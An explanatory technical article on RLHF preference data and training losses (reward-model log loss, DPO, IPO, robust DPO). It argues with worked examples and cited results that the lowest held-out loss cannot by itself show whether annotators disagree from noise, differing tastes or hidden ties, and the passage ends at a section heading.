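# Reading irreducible preference loss as a measure of human disagreement

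## Preference data, training losses and the sources of disagreement

Preference learning trains language models on human choices. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and fit a model that predicts them. The method is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a chat assistant. Training reduces the loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the choices people made. If those choices are not fully predictable, the loss on new choices levels off above zero, however good the model. Whether that level measures how much people disagree depends on how the choices come about and how the loss is calculated from them.

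### How developers collect preference pairs

A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate responses, and an annotator picks the better one. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives an example in which one response is just "Paris" and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and has the Eiffel Tower. If the prompt was "What is the capital of France?", both responses name the right city, but some readers want only the word, some like the context, and some do not care.

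*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected preference data. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn chose between two responses. In one task they picked the more helpful and honest response, and in another the more harmful one. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, whether the worker had rated the chosen response slightly better or far better.

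In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI asked contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Other interfaces let annotators declare a tie. Lambert notes that almost everyone then reduces these judgments to "chosen" and "rejected".

Each comparison is stored as a triplet of the prompt, the preferred response and the other response, with no field for the annotator. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) takes this as the typical format. Usually there is also just one choice per pair; Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by just one contractor each, to save money. Even where several people contributed, the published data may not show who gave which answer. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, wanted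 to compare the judgments of different annotator pools but could not use HelpSteer2, a well-known open dataset, because it contains only aggregated scores and no annotator identities. Jha found that few datasets keep each annotator's label.

So the typical record of the Paris pair shows only that one person preferred the long answer once, not whether nine people in ten would agree or whether the same person would choose it again next week.

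### From choices to probabilities

The natural quantity to predict is the choice probability: the chance that a randomly drawn annotator, asked once, picks the first response of a given pair. The usual tool for it is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the choice probability a function of the difference between the two scores:

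$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the long Paris answer scores 1.8 and the short one 1.0, the difference is 0.8 and the model predicts that the long answer wins about 69% of the time. Only the difference affects the prediction, so scores of 101.8 and 101.0 would also give 69%, and equal scores would give 50%.

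The formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it by assuming that each annotator is perfectly consistent and has a personal bias toward or against each response, so the only randomness is in which annotator judges the pair. They add that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the act of judging instead. A 69% preference for the long Paris answer could therefore mean that 69 of 100 annotators always pick it, or that each of the 100 picks it 69% of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) combines the two sources by giving each annotator their own utility for a response and adding a new random perturbation to it at every judgment. Training then fits one shared score to everyone's pooled choices.

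### The reward-model loss and the DPO loss

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each response a score. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the choices people made:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected response (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. In RLHF, the trained reward model then scores a language model's outputs during a second round of training.

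Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model itself on the preference pairs. In place of a score it uses the amount by which training has raised or lowered the probability of a response, relative to a frozen reference copy of the model:

$$s(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

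The loss then has the same form as before, with $s$ in place of $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The model in training assigns a response the probability $\pi_\theta$, the reference copy assigns it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the long Paris answer and halved that of the short one. The difference inside $\sigma$ is then 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln ½), or about 0.14, which gives a 53% predicted probability that the annotator prefers the long answer. Sizeable changes in the language model's probabilities can therefore produce only a weak prediction about the annotator.

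The two losses share a baseline of −ln(0.5) = 0.693. A reward model has this loss when it gives both responses the same score, because the difference is then zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half. A DPO run normally starts from the same value, because the model in training begins as a copy of the reference and $s$ is zero for both responses. Course notes from walkinglabs give this as the reason early training logs often show a figure near 0.69. A loss below 0.693 on new data means the model predicts people's choices better than a coin toss.

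### What log loss measures on a single pair

Both formulas are cases of log loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the choice actually made. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The table shows the loss for three possible predictions on the Paris pair. The last column is for the case where seven in ten annotators would choose the long answer.

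| Predicted probability of the long answer | Loss if the annotator picks long | Loss if the annotator picks short | Average loss if 7 in 10 pick long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |

A confident prediction has a low loss when it is right and a much higher one when it is wrong. If annotators split seven to three, predicting 0.9 for the majority choice gives a higher average loss than predicting 0.5. The best prediction is 0.7, the true choice probability, which still gives an average loss of 0.611. A better model would not lower this loss unless it had some information about who was answering.

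A model's loss can stop falling before it reaches zero. The loss floor is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor could reach on new data, given the information it is shown. It depends on how evenly people's choices split across all the pairs. The plateau is the level at which a particular model's measured loss stops falling. It may be above the floor, for instance because the model is too small or has seen too few pairs.

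The loss needs to be measured on new data because a large model can memorize the pairs it trains on, including any accidental labels, and push its training loss toward zero. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from each ranking into one dataset, their reward model overfit after a single pass. A training loss near zero therefore doesn't show that people agree.

### The appeal of reading disagreement off the loss

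Held-out loss is attractive as a measure of disagreement mostly because it is cheap. The direct way to measure how much people disagree about a pair is to have several of them label it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple labels could help identify where their contractors disagreed. But five labels per pair cost about five times as much as one, and a developer with a fixed budget would usually rather have five times as many pairs. The loss on held-out pairs costs nothing extra to collect because it is a by-product of ordinary training, and anyone can compute it for old datasets whose annotators are no longer available.

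A model trained on one choice per pair can still learn a probability such as 0.7, because it pools similar cases. If the data contain thousands of pairs with a terse reply and a fuller one, and the fuller one wins 70% of them, the model does best by predicting about 0.7 for the next such pair. Bai and colleagues checked whether predicted probabilities matched the rate at which crowdworkers chose each response. The match was very close for models trained only on helpfulness data, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. This supports taking the probabilities seriously, but it only checks averages. A model could be accurate for terse replies in general and still give the wrong probability for a particular pair, such as one about Paris.

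Statisticians divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible randomness in the data. *RewardUQ* (2026) adopts the common assumption that all the aleatoric uncertainty in preference data is in the label, as if each choice were the toss of a weighted coin. On that assumption, the loss floor measures how random the labels are, but it doesn't identify what makes them random.

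### Four reasons why two labels differ

If two annotators get the Paris pair and one picks the short answer while the other picks the long one, there are at least four possible explanations.

Within-person noise is variation in the answers one person would give to the same pair on different occasions. For example, an annotator who prefers an answer with context in the morning may prefer just "Paris" in the afternoon. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, list fatigue, the order of items and a tendency to settle for a good-enough answer among the things that shift people's responses over time.

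Two people may also disagree because they want different things. This is a form of persistent disagreement, which consists of the differences between people that remain when each is asked again. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted examples of split judgments by hand and found that frequent causes included taste in response style, such as how a response should be organized, and prompts with more than one valid interpretation. Value disagreement, which comes from what people care about, is only a part of persistent disagreement, because a person who has misread the instructions will misread them again tomorrow.

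It could also be that neither annotator had a preference. A hidden tie occurs when an annotator has no preference, or cannot compare the answers, but has to choose one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) groups ties, abstentions, refusals and incomparable options as responses that a two-way form cannot record. Someone who finds the long Paris answer more informative and the short one more to the point may have no overall ranking. Bai and colleagues probably removed many hidden ties by discarding the weakest preferences. A dataset filtered this way should give a lower loss than an unfiltered one from the same people.

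Finally, the label may not match the annotator's preference because of a recording error. An annotator may prefer the long answer but click the short one, or a script may swap two columns. Asking for the better response in one task and the worse in another, as Anthropic did, can also lead to such errors. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, count participant and administrator errors among the unavoidable sources of disagreement, even in simple tasks.

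These categories overlap somewhat. A slip of the mouse would look like within-person noise if the annotator saw the pair again, while an annotator who has no preference and always clicks the left-hand option would appear to have a steady taste. The stored triplet doesn't show which source produced the label.

### Disagreement as noise and as information

Researchers have treated such differences in two ways. On one view each pair has a better response, annotators are imperfect instruments for finding it, and disagreement is error to remove. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) takes this line when it lists annotator disagreement among the causes of annotation errors, which in two-way data amount to flipped labels. Some training methods build the assumption in. Robust DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it, supposes that a fixed share $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped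 and corrects the loss accordingly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,A \;-\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,B$$

Here $A$ is the DPO loss on the labels as recorded, and $B$ is the DPO loss with every label reversed. The second term subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels. The formula is ordinary DPO when $\epsilon$ is zero and breaks down when $\epsilon$ is one half, because the labels are then pure noise. Practical results also support averaging over people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common label among three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting cancels out independent mistakes, but it also overrules annotators in the minority who sincerely disagree.

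The other view is that many pairs have no single correct label, and that the spread of answers is information about the people who gave them. Xu and Jurgens describe a broad movement in language research toward this view, with models that predict each annotator's answer or the whole distribution of answers. Part of the motivation is fairness, since a majority label can hide a minority's perspective. Ouyang and colleagues raise the same concern about their own data and suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of annotators from that group might deserve more weight.

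Kraus and Kroll place tasks on a scale between the two views. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so a label that differs from it is a mistake. Judging whether a text is sexist depends on the annotator's background and beliefs, so they would keep the disagreement there, though they grant that some of it will still come from carelessness. The Paris pair involves both kinds of judgment, because annotators can reasonably disagree about how much to say about the capital but not about which city it is.

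The same loss has a different meaning under each view. If every pair in a dataset splits nine to one, the best possible log loss is about 0.325. On the noise view, this reflects a 10% error rate, and a developer might respond with clearer instructions or more careful annotators. On the other view, one person in ten has a different preference, which better instructions would not change. Saravanan and colleagues suggest denoising the labels if the variation is random, personalizing the model if people stably differ, and asking further or abstaining if the form has hidden the fact that someone has no preference. For the Paris question, that would mean training on the majority's choice, giving terse answers to the users who like them, or finding out whether users care which answer they get.

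## What the lowest achievable loss consists of

When annotators split seven to three on the Paris pair, their disagreement contributes 0.611 to the average log loss, and any loss above that comes from the prediction. The same division holds exactly for a whole dataset, but using it to measure disagreement requires care. A reward model may be unable to produce the right predictions, and the lowest achievable loss depends on the information available to the predictor and the loss function the developer chose.

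### Entropy plus divergence

Take one preference pair with choice probability $p$, for which a model predicts $q$. With probability $p$ the annotator picks the first response and the loss is $-\ln q$. Otherwise the loss is $-\ln(1-q)$. The expected loss is therefore:

$$\ell(p,q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

Adding and subtracting the loss of a perfect prediction, $q = p$, splits this into two parts:

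$$\ell(p,q) = \underbrace{-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)}_{H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the choice. It is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when annotators split evenly. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the true one. It can't be negative because $\ln t$ never exceeds $t-1$, so $-D(p\,\|\,q)$ is at most $(q-p)+(p-q)=0$. The divergence is zero only when $q = p$. For the Paris pair, the entropy is 0.611. Predicting 0.5 adds a divergence of 0.082, and predicting 0.9 adds 0.154.

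Now let $X$ stand for a prompt with its two responses and $Y$ for the label. Averaging over all pairs gives:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = H(Y\mid X) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(p(X)\,\|\,q(X))\big]$$

The lowest achievable loss is the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$, which is the average of $H(p)$ over the pairs. Since the divergence is never negative, any model's expected loss on new data is an upper bound on this entropy.

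None of this is specific to preferences. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that even an omniscient predictor has a log loss above zero, and defines the reducible error as the expected divergence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the same identity to argue that more parameters and data shrink only the reducible part. Researchers have read a plateau as entropy since at least *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which justifies this reading with the idea that a model with unlimited data, size and compute could match the true distribution exactly. That idea can fail for reward models, as the Bradley-Terry results below show.

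### The same floor with different error rates

The loss floor is an average over pairs, so very different datasets can have the same floor. Suppose 60% of pairs have a choice probability of 0.95 and the other 40% have 0.6. The floor is 0.6 × 0.199 + 0.4 × 0.673 = 0.388 nats. The Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%. A dataset in which every pair has a choice probability near 0.869 has the same floor but a Bayes error of 13%.

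| Dataset | Loss floor | Bayes error | Chance that two random annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs at 0.95, 40% at 0.6 | 0.388 | 19% | 25% |
| Every pair at 0.869 | 0.388 | 13% | 23% |
| 44% of pairs unanimous, 56% evenly split | 0.388 | 28% | 28% |

The bottom two rows are the extremes. Entropy rises steeply when the minority is small and flattens out near an even split, so a floor of 0.388 is compatible with any Bayes error from 13% to 28%. A developer would want to know which case applies, because clearer instructions might help everywhere in the evenly spread dataset, while nearly half the pairs in the polarized one need no attention.

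Some writers use "irreducible entropy" and "Bayes error" interchangeably. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) define reducible loss as test loss minus the "irreducible entropy (Bayes error)" of the data. This is harmless in their work because they only subtract the quantity, but reading a loss floor of 0.388 as a 39% error rate would be badly wrong.

### Loss from the Bradley-Terry formula

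A reward model gives each response one score, so its predicted probabilities for different pairs have to be consistent with each other. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant, which contains the entropy, plus the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Training with unlimited data therefore finds the closest set of probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula allows, which statisticians call a projection. If the true probabilities fit the formula, the divergence falls to zero and the loss reaches the floor; otherwise, some divergence remains.

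Consistency requires that log-odds add across pairs. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the odds are four to one in each case, so the model must predict that A beats C with odds of sixteen to one, or 94% of the time. If people prefer A to C only 80% of the time, no scores fit all three pairs.

Cycles are the clearest case. Imagine three answers to the Paris question: one just names the city, one adds the Eiffel Tower, and one adds the date 987. Three equally large groups of annotators rank them as follows:

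- plain, tower, date
- tower, date, plain
- date, plain, tower

Each group is perfectly consistent, but in the pooled choices, plain beats tower two times in three, tower beats date two times in three, and date beats plain two times in three. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses a cycle with these probabilities to show that no single score per response can reproduce it. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, a reward model minimizes its loss by giving all the answers the same score and predicting 50% for every pair. Its loss is then 0.693 nats, while the entropy of a two-to-one split is 0.637 nats. The remaining 0.057 nats is misfit. A model that took both responses as input and predicted a probability directly could remove it, even though the annotators would disagree just as much.

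Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection result on synthetic data with 16 items. They used one set of choice probabilities that fit the Bradley-Terry formula and another with three-way cycles added in a way that left the best-fitting scores unchanged. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the target in both cases, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the consistent data and 6.6 points on the cyclic data. With 128 comparisons, the average errors were 6.9 and 10.2 points, so more data reduced both errors but did not eliminate the gap between them.

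The size of the misfit in real preference data is less clear. Pukdee and colleagues show that the formula is appropriate when the winning and losing responses to a prompt are independent of each other. They suggest suspecting a misfit when the responses are far from independent, for example when someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one, but they also say that independence may be hard to test on text.

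The lowest achievable loss also depends on the model's internal representation of the text. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the loss above the floor into an embedding loss, which arises when the representation doesn't distinguish certain responses, and an agreement cost, which arises when no single score fits the distinctions it does make. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, larger representations lowered the embedding loss but raised the agreement cost, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. A plateau that persists with a larger model therefore isn't necessarily entropy.

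### What the predictor knows about the annotator

The floor also depends on what information the predictor has. Let $A$ be the annotator's identity. Then:

$$H(Y\mid X) = H(Y\mid X,A) + I(Y;A\mid X)$$

$H(Y\mid X,A)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows both the pair and the annotator. $I(Y;A\mid X)$ is the mutual information between the label and the annotator given the pair, which is the average reduction in uncertainty from learning who the annotator is. If $A$ identifies individuals, $H(Y\mid X,A)$ is roughly within-person noise and $I(Y;A\mid X)$ is roughly persistent disagreement. If $A$ identifies only groups, $H(Y\mid X,A)$ also includes differences between people in the same group.

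Suppose half the annotators choose the long Paris answer 90% of the time and the other half choose the short one 90% of the time. Together they split evenly, so a predictor that doesn't know the group can do no better than 0.693. If it knows the group, it can predict 0.9 or 0.1 as appropriate and reach 0.325. Two other populations give the same floor without group identity:

| Population judging the pair | Floor without group identity | Floor with group identity | Mutual information |
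|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups, each 90% sure, in opposite directions | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Two equal groups, each certain, in opposite directions | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Everyone undecided, at 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

A typical preference dataset doesn't record who answered, so it supports only the first column of figures. Whether the other two columns can be recovered from anonymous choices is a separate question.

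*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound for annotators in $K$ groups, each giving at least a share $\rho$ of the labels on every prompt. The loss of a single Bradley-Terry model is at least the average entropy within the groups plus $2\rho K$ times the variance between the groups' choice probabilities. For the two 90% groups judging one pair, this gives 0.325 + 0.32 = 0.645, slightly below the true minimum of 0.693. The bound can be much looser over many pairs, because it averages each group's probabilities for a prompt before comparing groups, so opposite differences can cancel.

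This extra loss comes at least partly from missing information, since no predictor could avoid it on a single pair without some clue about the group. Shen and colleagues present it as a limitation of using a single Bradley-Terry model, but their own experiments show how much such clues can help. One test used RPR, a dataset that labels pairs by stated criteria such as humor or scientific rigor, so the criterion stands in for the annotator. A single reward model that was not given the criterion averaged 66% accuracy and got only 33% on scientific rigor, evidently because training on the other criteria pushed its predictions the wrong way. A system that used the criterion to weight ten sets of scores averaged 82%, with 81% on scientific rigor. The difference is probably larger than it would be in ordinary data, because the researchers left out training pairs on which all the criteria agreed.

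The prompt can also contain clues about the annotator. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own side of the conversations they judged, so a model might predict some of a worker's preferences from their writing. The lowest achievable loss could therefore be lower on such a dataset than on one where the same people judged responses to other people's prompts, even if they disagreed equally about the responses in both.

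### Why only held-out loss counts

Memorization can push training loss toward zero because the lowest possible loss on the training data depends on the recorded labels, not the true choice probabilities. If each pair has one label, the recorded share for the winner is 100%, so the entropy of the recorded labels is zero. The model can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the winner's score and the loser's. A gap of 5 gives a loss of 0.007, and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005.

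Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, warn against confusing a single person's recorded choice with a unanimous preference. They derive what perfectly optimized DPO should do if a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the winner:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

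If $\beta$ is 0.1 and 70% of people prefer the long Paris answer, training should multiply the ratio of the long answer's probability to the short one's by about 4,800. If the dataset contains one vote for the long answer and a developer treats it as $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side is infinite.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, find that on such single-label data the minimum of the DPO loss does not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice, DPO models still resemble their reference models, which Hu and colleagues attribute to early stopping, weight decay and other limits on training. The final training loss therefore depends on when and how the developer stopped the run.

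Memorization shows up as a high loss on new pairs. Suppose a model has learned to be 99% confident and favors the majority's choice on new pairs like the Paris one. If annotators split seven to three, its average loss is 1.39, about twice that of a coin toss. Memorization can't always bring training loss to zero. If ten people label the same pair and split seven to three, no model that lacks their identities can get below 0.611 on those ten labels. A reward model also can't fit all the labels if they form a cycle, even with only one label per pair.

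Held-out loss can fall below the floor by chance because it is an average over a finite sample. On 1,000 pairs like the Paris one, the standard error for a perfect predictor is about 0.012 nats. The loss is also not comparable if the held-out choices come from different people than the training choices. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* describes the equivalent problem for images, where the best loss of a model trained on one collection and tested on another is the second collection's entropy plus the divergence between the two. If a model learns from annotators who split seven to three and is then tested on a pool that splits evenly, its loss is 0.780 nats, of which only 0.693 is the new pool's disagreement.

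### Which training objectives have a readable floor

Developers can use losses other than log loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) treats reward modeling as a classification problem that allows many loss functions, including the logistic loss, which gives the usual reward-model loss. Each has its own lowest expected value. The table compares these values for several losses on one pair, assuming the model can express whatever score difference minimizes each loss.

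| Objective | Everyone agrees | Seven to three | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model log loss | 0 | 0.611 | 0.693 |
| DPO | 0 | 0.611 | 0.693 |
| IPO, with $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 0 | 21 | 25 |
| Hinge loss, with a margin of 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 1 |
| Log loss with a margin of 1 | 0 | 1.105 | 1.313 |
| Log loss with 10% label smoothing | 0.325 | 0.641 | 0.693 |

The lowest possible reward-model loss is an entropy. The loss plateaus at that value only if the choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, at least approximately, and the model has learned their probabilities well.

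DPO needs a further condition for its loss to reach the entropy, because its scores come from the language model's own probabilities. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that minimizing the DPO loss projects the true scores onto those the language model can express. The lowest DPO loss equals the entropy if the model can set the probability of every response freely, or can otherwise express the true scores. Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so neither condition is guaranteed.

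Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter, which raises the first response's probability while lowering the second's. When most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO ranks the first above the second, reversing the true order, even with unlimited data from a perfect Bradley-Terry process. If annotators instead compared all three pairs equally often, the lowest DPO loss would be 0.651, against an entropy of 0.510. Language models are far more flexible than this, so the example doesn't show how large the gap is in practice. But in the paper's language-model experiments, a version of DPO with extra adjustable variables matched held-out human preferences better than standard DPO did, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to toy cases.

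DPO runs may also end far from their minimum loss. Chen and colleagues measured how often models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, did so for 42% of pairs, while a perfectly optimized model would have done so for 90% to 100%, depending on $\beta$. This gap doesn't directly measure excess loss, because it is based on raw probabilities and the DPO loss depends on changes relative to the reference model. But it is a reason not to assume that a finished DPO run has reached the lowest achievable loss.

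Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a relative of DPO that replaces log loss with a squared error. In the form that Hu and colleagues give, it pushes the difference in log probability ratios, $h$, toward a fixed target of $1/(2\lambda)$ in favor of the winner, where $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$. For a pair with choice probability $p$, the expected loss works out as:

$$\left(h-\frac{2p-1}{2\lambda}\right)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda^2}$$

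The last term is the lowest possible loss for the pair. It is a variance that grows with disagreement, but it also depends on $\lambda$, and doubling $\lambda$ cuts it to a quarter. Multiplying it by $2\lambda^2$ gives the chance that two random annotators disagree. This reading can fail across several pairs, because IPO can reach every pair's minimum only if the value of $2p-1$ for A over C is the sum of its values for A over B and B over C. Bradley-Terry probabilities generally don't satisfy this condition, so IPO can leave extra loss even on data that a Bradley-Terry reward model fits perfectly.

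The hinge loss is zero once the winner leads by a set margin and grows linearly as the lead falls below that. With a margin of 1, its lowest expected value is twice the Bayes error. For a seven-to-three split this is 0.600, which is easy to mistake for the entropy of 0.611. Adding a margin to the log loss means the winner must lead by more to get the same loss, which raises the lowest expected loss even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

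Label smoothing replaces each recorded choice with a softer target, such as 90% for the winner and 10% for the loser. With those targets, the lowest loss on a unanimous pair is 0.325, the same as the ordinary log loss when one annotator in ten dissents. Smoothing adds less to the lowest loss as the split becomes more even, so subtracting a fixed 0.325 from the plateau would overcorrect. Smoothing also keeps training loss above zero, which can make a memorizing model look as if it has reached a limit set by human disagreement.

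Robust DPO reduces the lowest achievable loss, because its correction subtracts the label noise that the developer assumes. If annotators split nine to one on every pair and the developer sets the assumed flip rate to 10%, the lowest achievable loss is zero instead of 0.325, even if the minority sincerely preferred the other response.

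## Why anonymous single choices do not reveal the cause of disagreement

A developer who sets the flip rate in robust DPO to 10% assumes that a nine-to-one split is noise. It would be better to learn from the data whether this is true, but anonymous choices can't show it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a population with a sincere minority, a population of people who waver and a population with many hidden ties can produce exactly the same votes on a pair, and therefore the same loss floor, however many people label it.

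### Three quantities behind the votes

Score a preference for the first response as +1, a preference for the second as −1, and no preference as 0. If an annotator could answer the same pair many times, their scores would have an average, $m$. Someone who always prefers the long Paris answer has an $m$ of 1, someone who prefers it nine times in ten and the short one otherwise has an $m$ of 0.8, and someone who never has a preference has an $m$ of 0. Saravanan and colleagues describe a population's view of a pair with three numbers:

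- The average direction of preference, $\mu$, is the mean of $m$ over all annotators.
- Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of $m$ between annotators. It is zero if everyone has the same tendencies, however erratic each person is.
- The share of hidden ties, $\alpha$, is how often a randomly drawn annotator has no preference.

The model assumes that annotators with no preference choose by tossing a fair coin. The coin favors neither response, so it leaves the average unchanged, and the choice probability is:

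$$p = \frac{1+\mu}{2}$$

Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in this formula. With enough anonymous labels for a pair, a researcher can find $p$ and therefore $\mu$, but can learn nothing more from those labels.

### Three populations that split evenly

The simplest example is a 50/50 split, which three very different populations can produce:

| Population | $\mu$ | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Recorded split | Loss floor |
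|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, preferring each response half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50/50 | 0.693 |
| Two equal camps with firm, opposite preferences | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50/50 | 0.693 |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50/50 | 0.693 |

Personalization would help a population split into two camps, but not one whose members waver or have no preference. People who waver do want a particular answer at the moment of asking, but people with no preference would be happy with either. A developer with only the votes can't tell which of these situations applies.

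### How wide the range of explanations is

Uneven splits leave less room, but still a lot. Saravanan and colleagues show that the possible combinations of persistent disagreement and hidden ties are exactly the non-negative values that satisfy:

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

When annotators choose the long Paris answer 70% of the time, $\mu$ is 0.4. Hidden ties can then make up anywhere from 0 to 60% of responses, and persistent disagreement can be anywhere from 0 to 0.84 minus the share of hidden ties. At one extreme, every annotator picks the long answer 70% of the time. At another, 70% of annotators always pick it and 30% never do. It is also possible that 40% of annotators prefer the long answer and 60% have no preference. Half of those with no preference then choose the short answer, so it gets 30% of the votes although nobody prefers it.

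Nothing lies outside the region. An annotator who has no preference on a share $a$ of occasions can lean one way on at most the remaining $1-a$, so $|m| \le 1-a$. Averaging this over annotators gives the limit on hidden ties. Since $|m| \le 1$, it also follows that $m^2 \le |m| \le 1-a$. The average of $m^2$ is $\tau+\mu^2$, so averaging this inequality gives the limit on persistent disagreement.

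Saravanan and colleagues show that every point inside the region is possible by constructing a population for each one. If all annotators have identical tendencies, $\tau$ is zero. If each annotator either firmly prefers the first response, firmly prefers the second, or never has a preference, $\tau$ reaches its upper limit. Mixing these two populations in different proportions gives every value in between, while $\mu$ and $\alpha$ stay the same.

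The upper limits on hidden ties and persistent disagreement approach zero as the vote approaches unanimity. If 95% of annotators choose the same response, hidden ties can account for at most 10% of responses, and persistent disagreement can be at most 0.19. Near-unanimous votes therefore rule out widespread disagreement of any kind, at least if the coin is fair.

### Why no test can do better than chance

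Suppose a researcher knows that a dataset comes from one of two populations that have the same choice probability on every pair, and designs a test to decide which. The votes have the same distribution in both cases, so the test selects the second population with the same probability, $t$, whichever one the data came from. Its error rate is $t$ if the data came from the first population and $1-t$ if they came from the second. The average of these rates is one half, the same as for a coin toss, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

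This argument holds for any number of votes and any test, and it also applies to decisions. If personalization is right for one population and removing noise is right for the other, any rule based on the votes will choose wrongly for one of them at least half the time. Votes on other pairs don't help if the populations match on those pairs too.

Saravanan and colleagues used only simulated annotators and did not train a reward model or any other preference model. In one simulation, they set $\mu$ to 0.4 and drew 100,000 votes from each of many populations spread over the region. The recorded averages were essentially the same for all of them. In another, they generated 360 pairs, a third each calling for removing noise, personalizing, and asking further questions. The rule that represented anonymous votes always chose to remove noise, so by design it was right for a third of the pairs. These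 results illustrate the theorem but don't add evidence for it, which it doesn't need. They also don't show where real preference pairs lie in the region, for example whether hidden ties are common or rare.

### What this means for the loss

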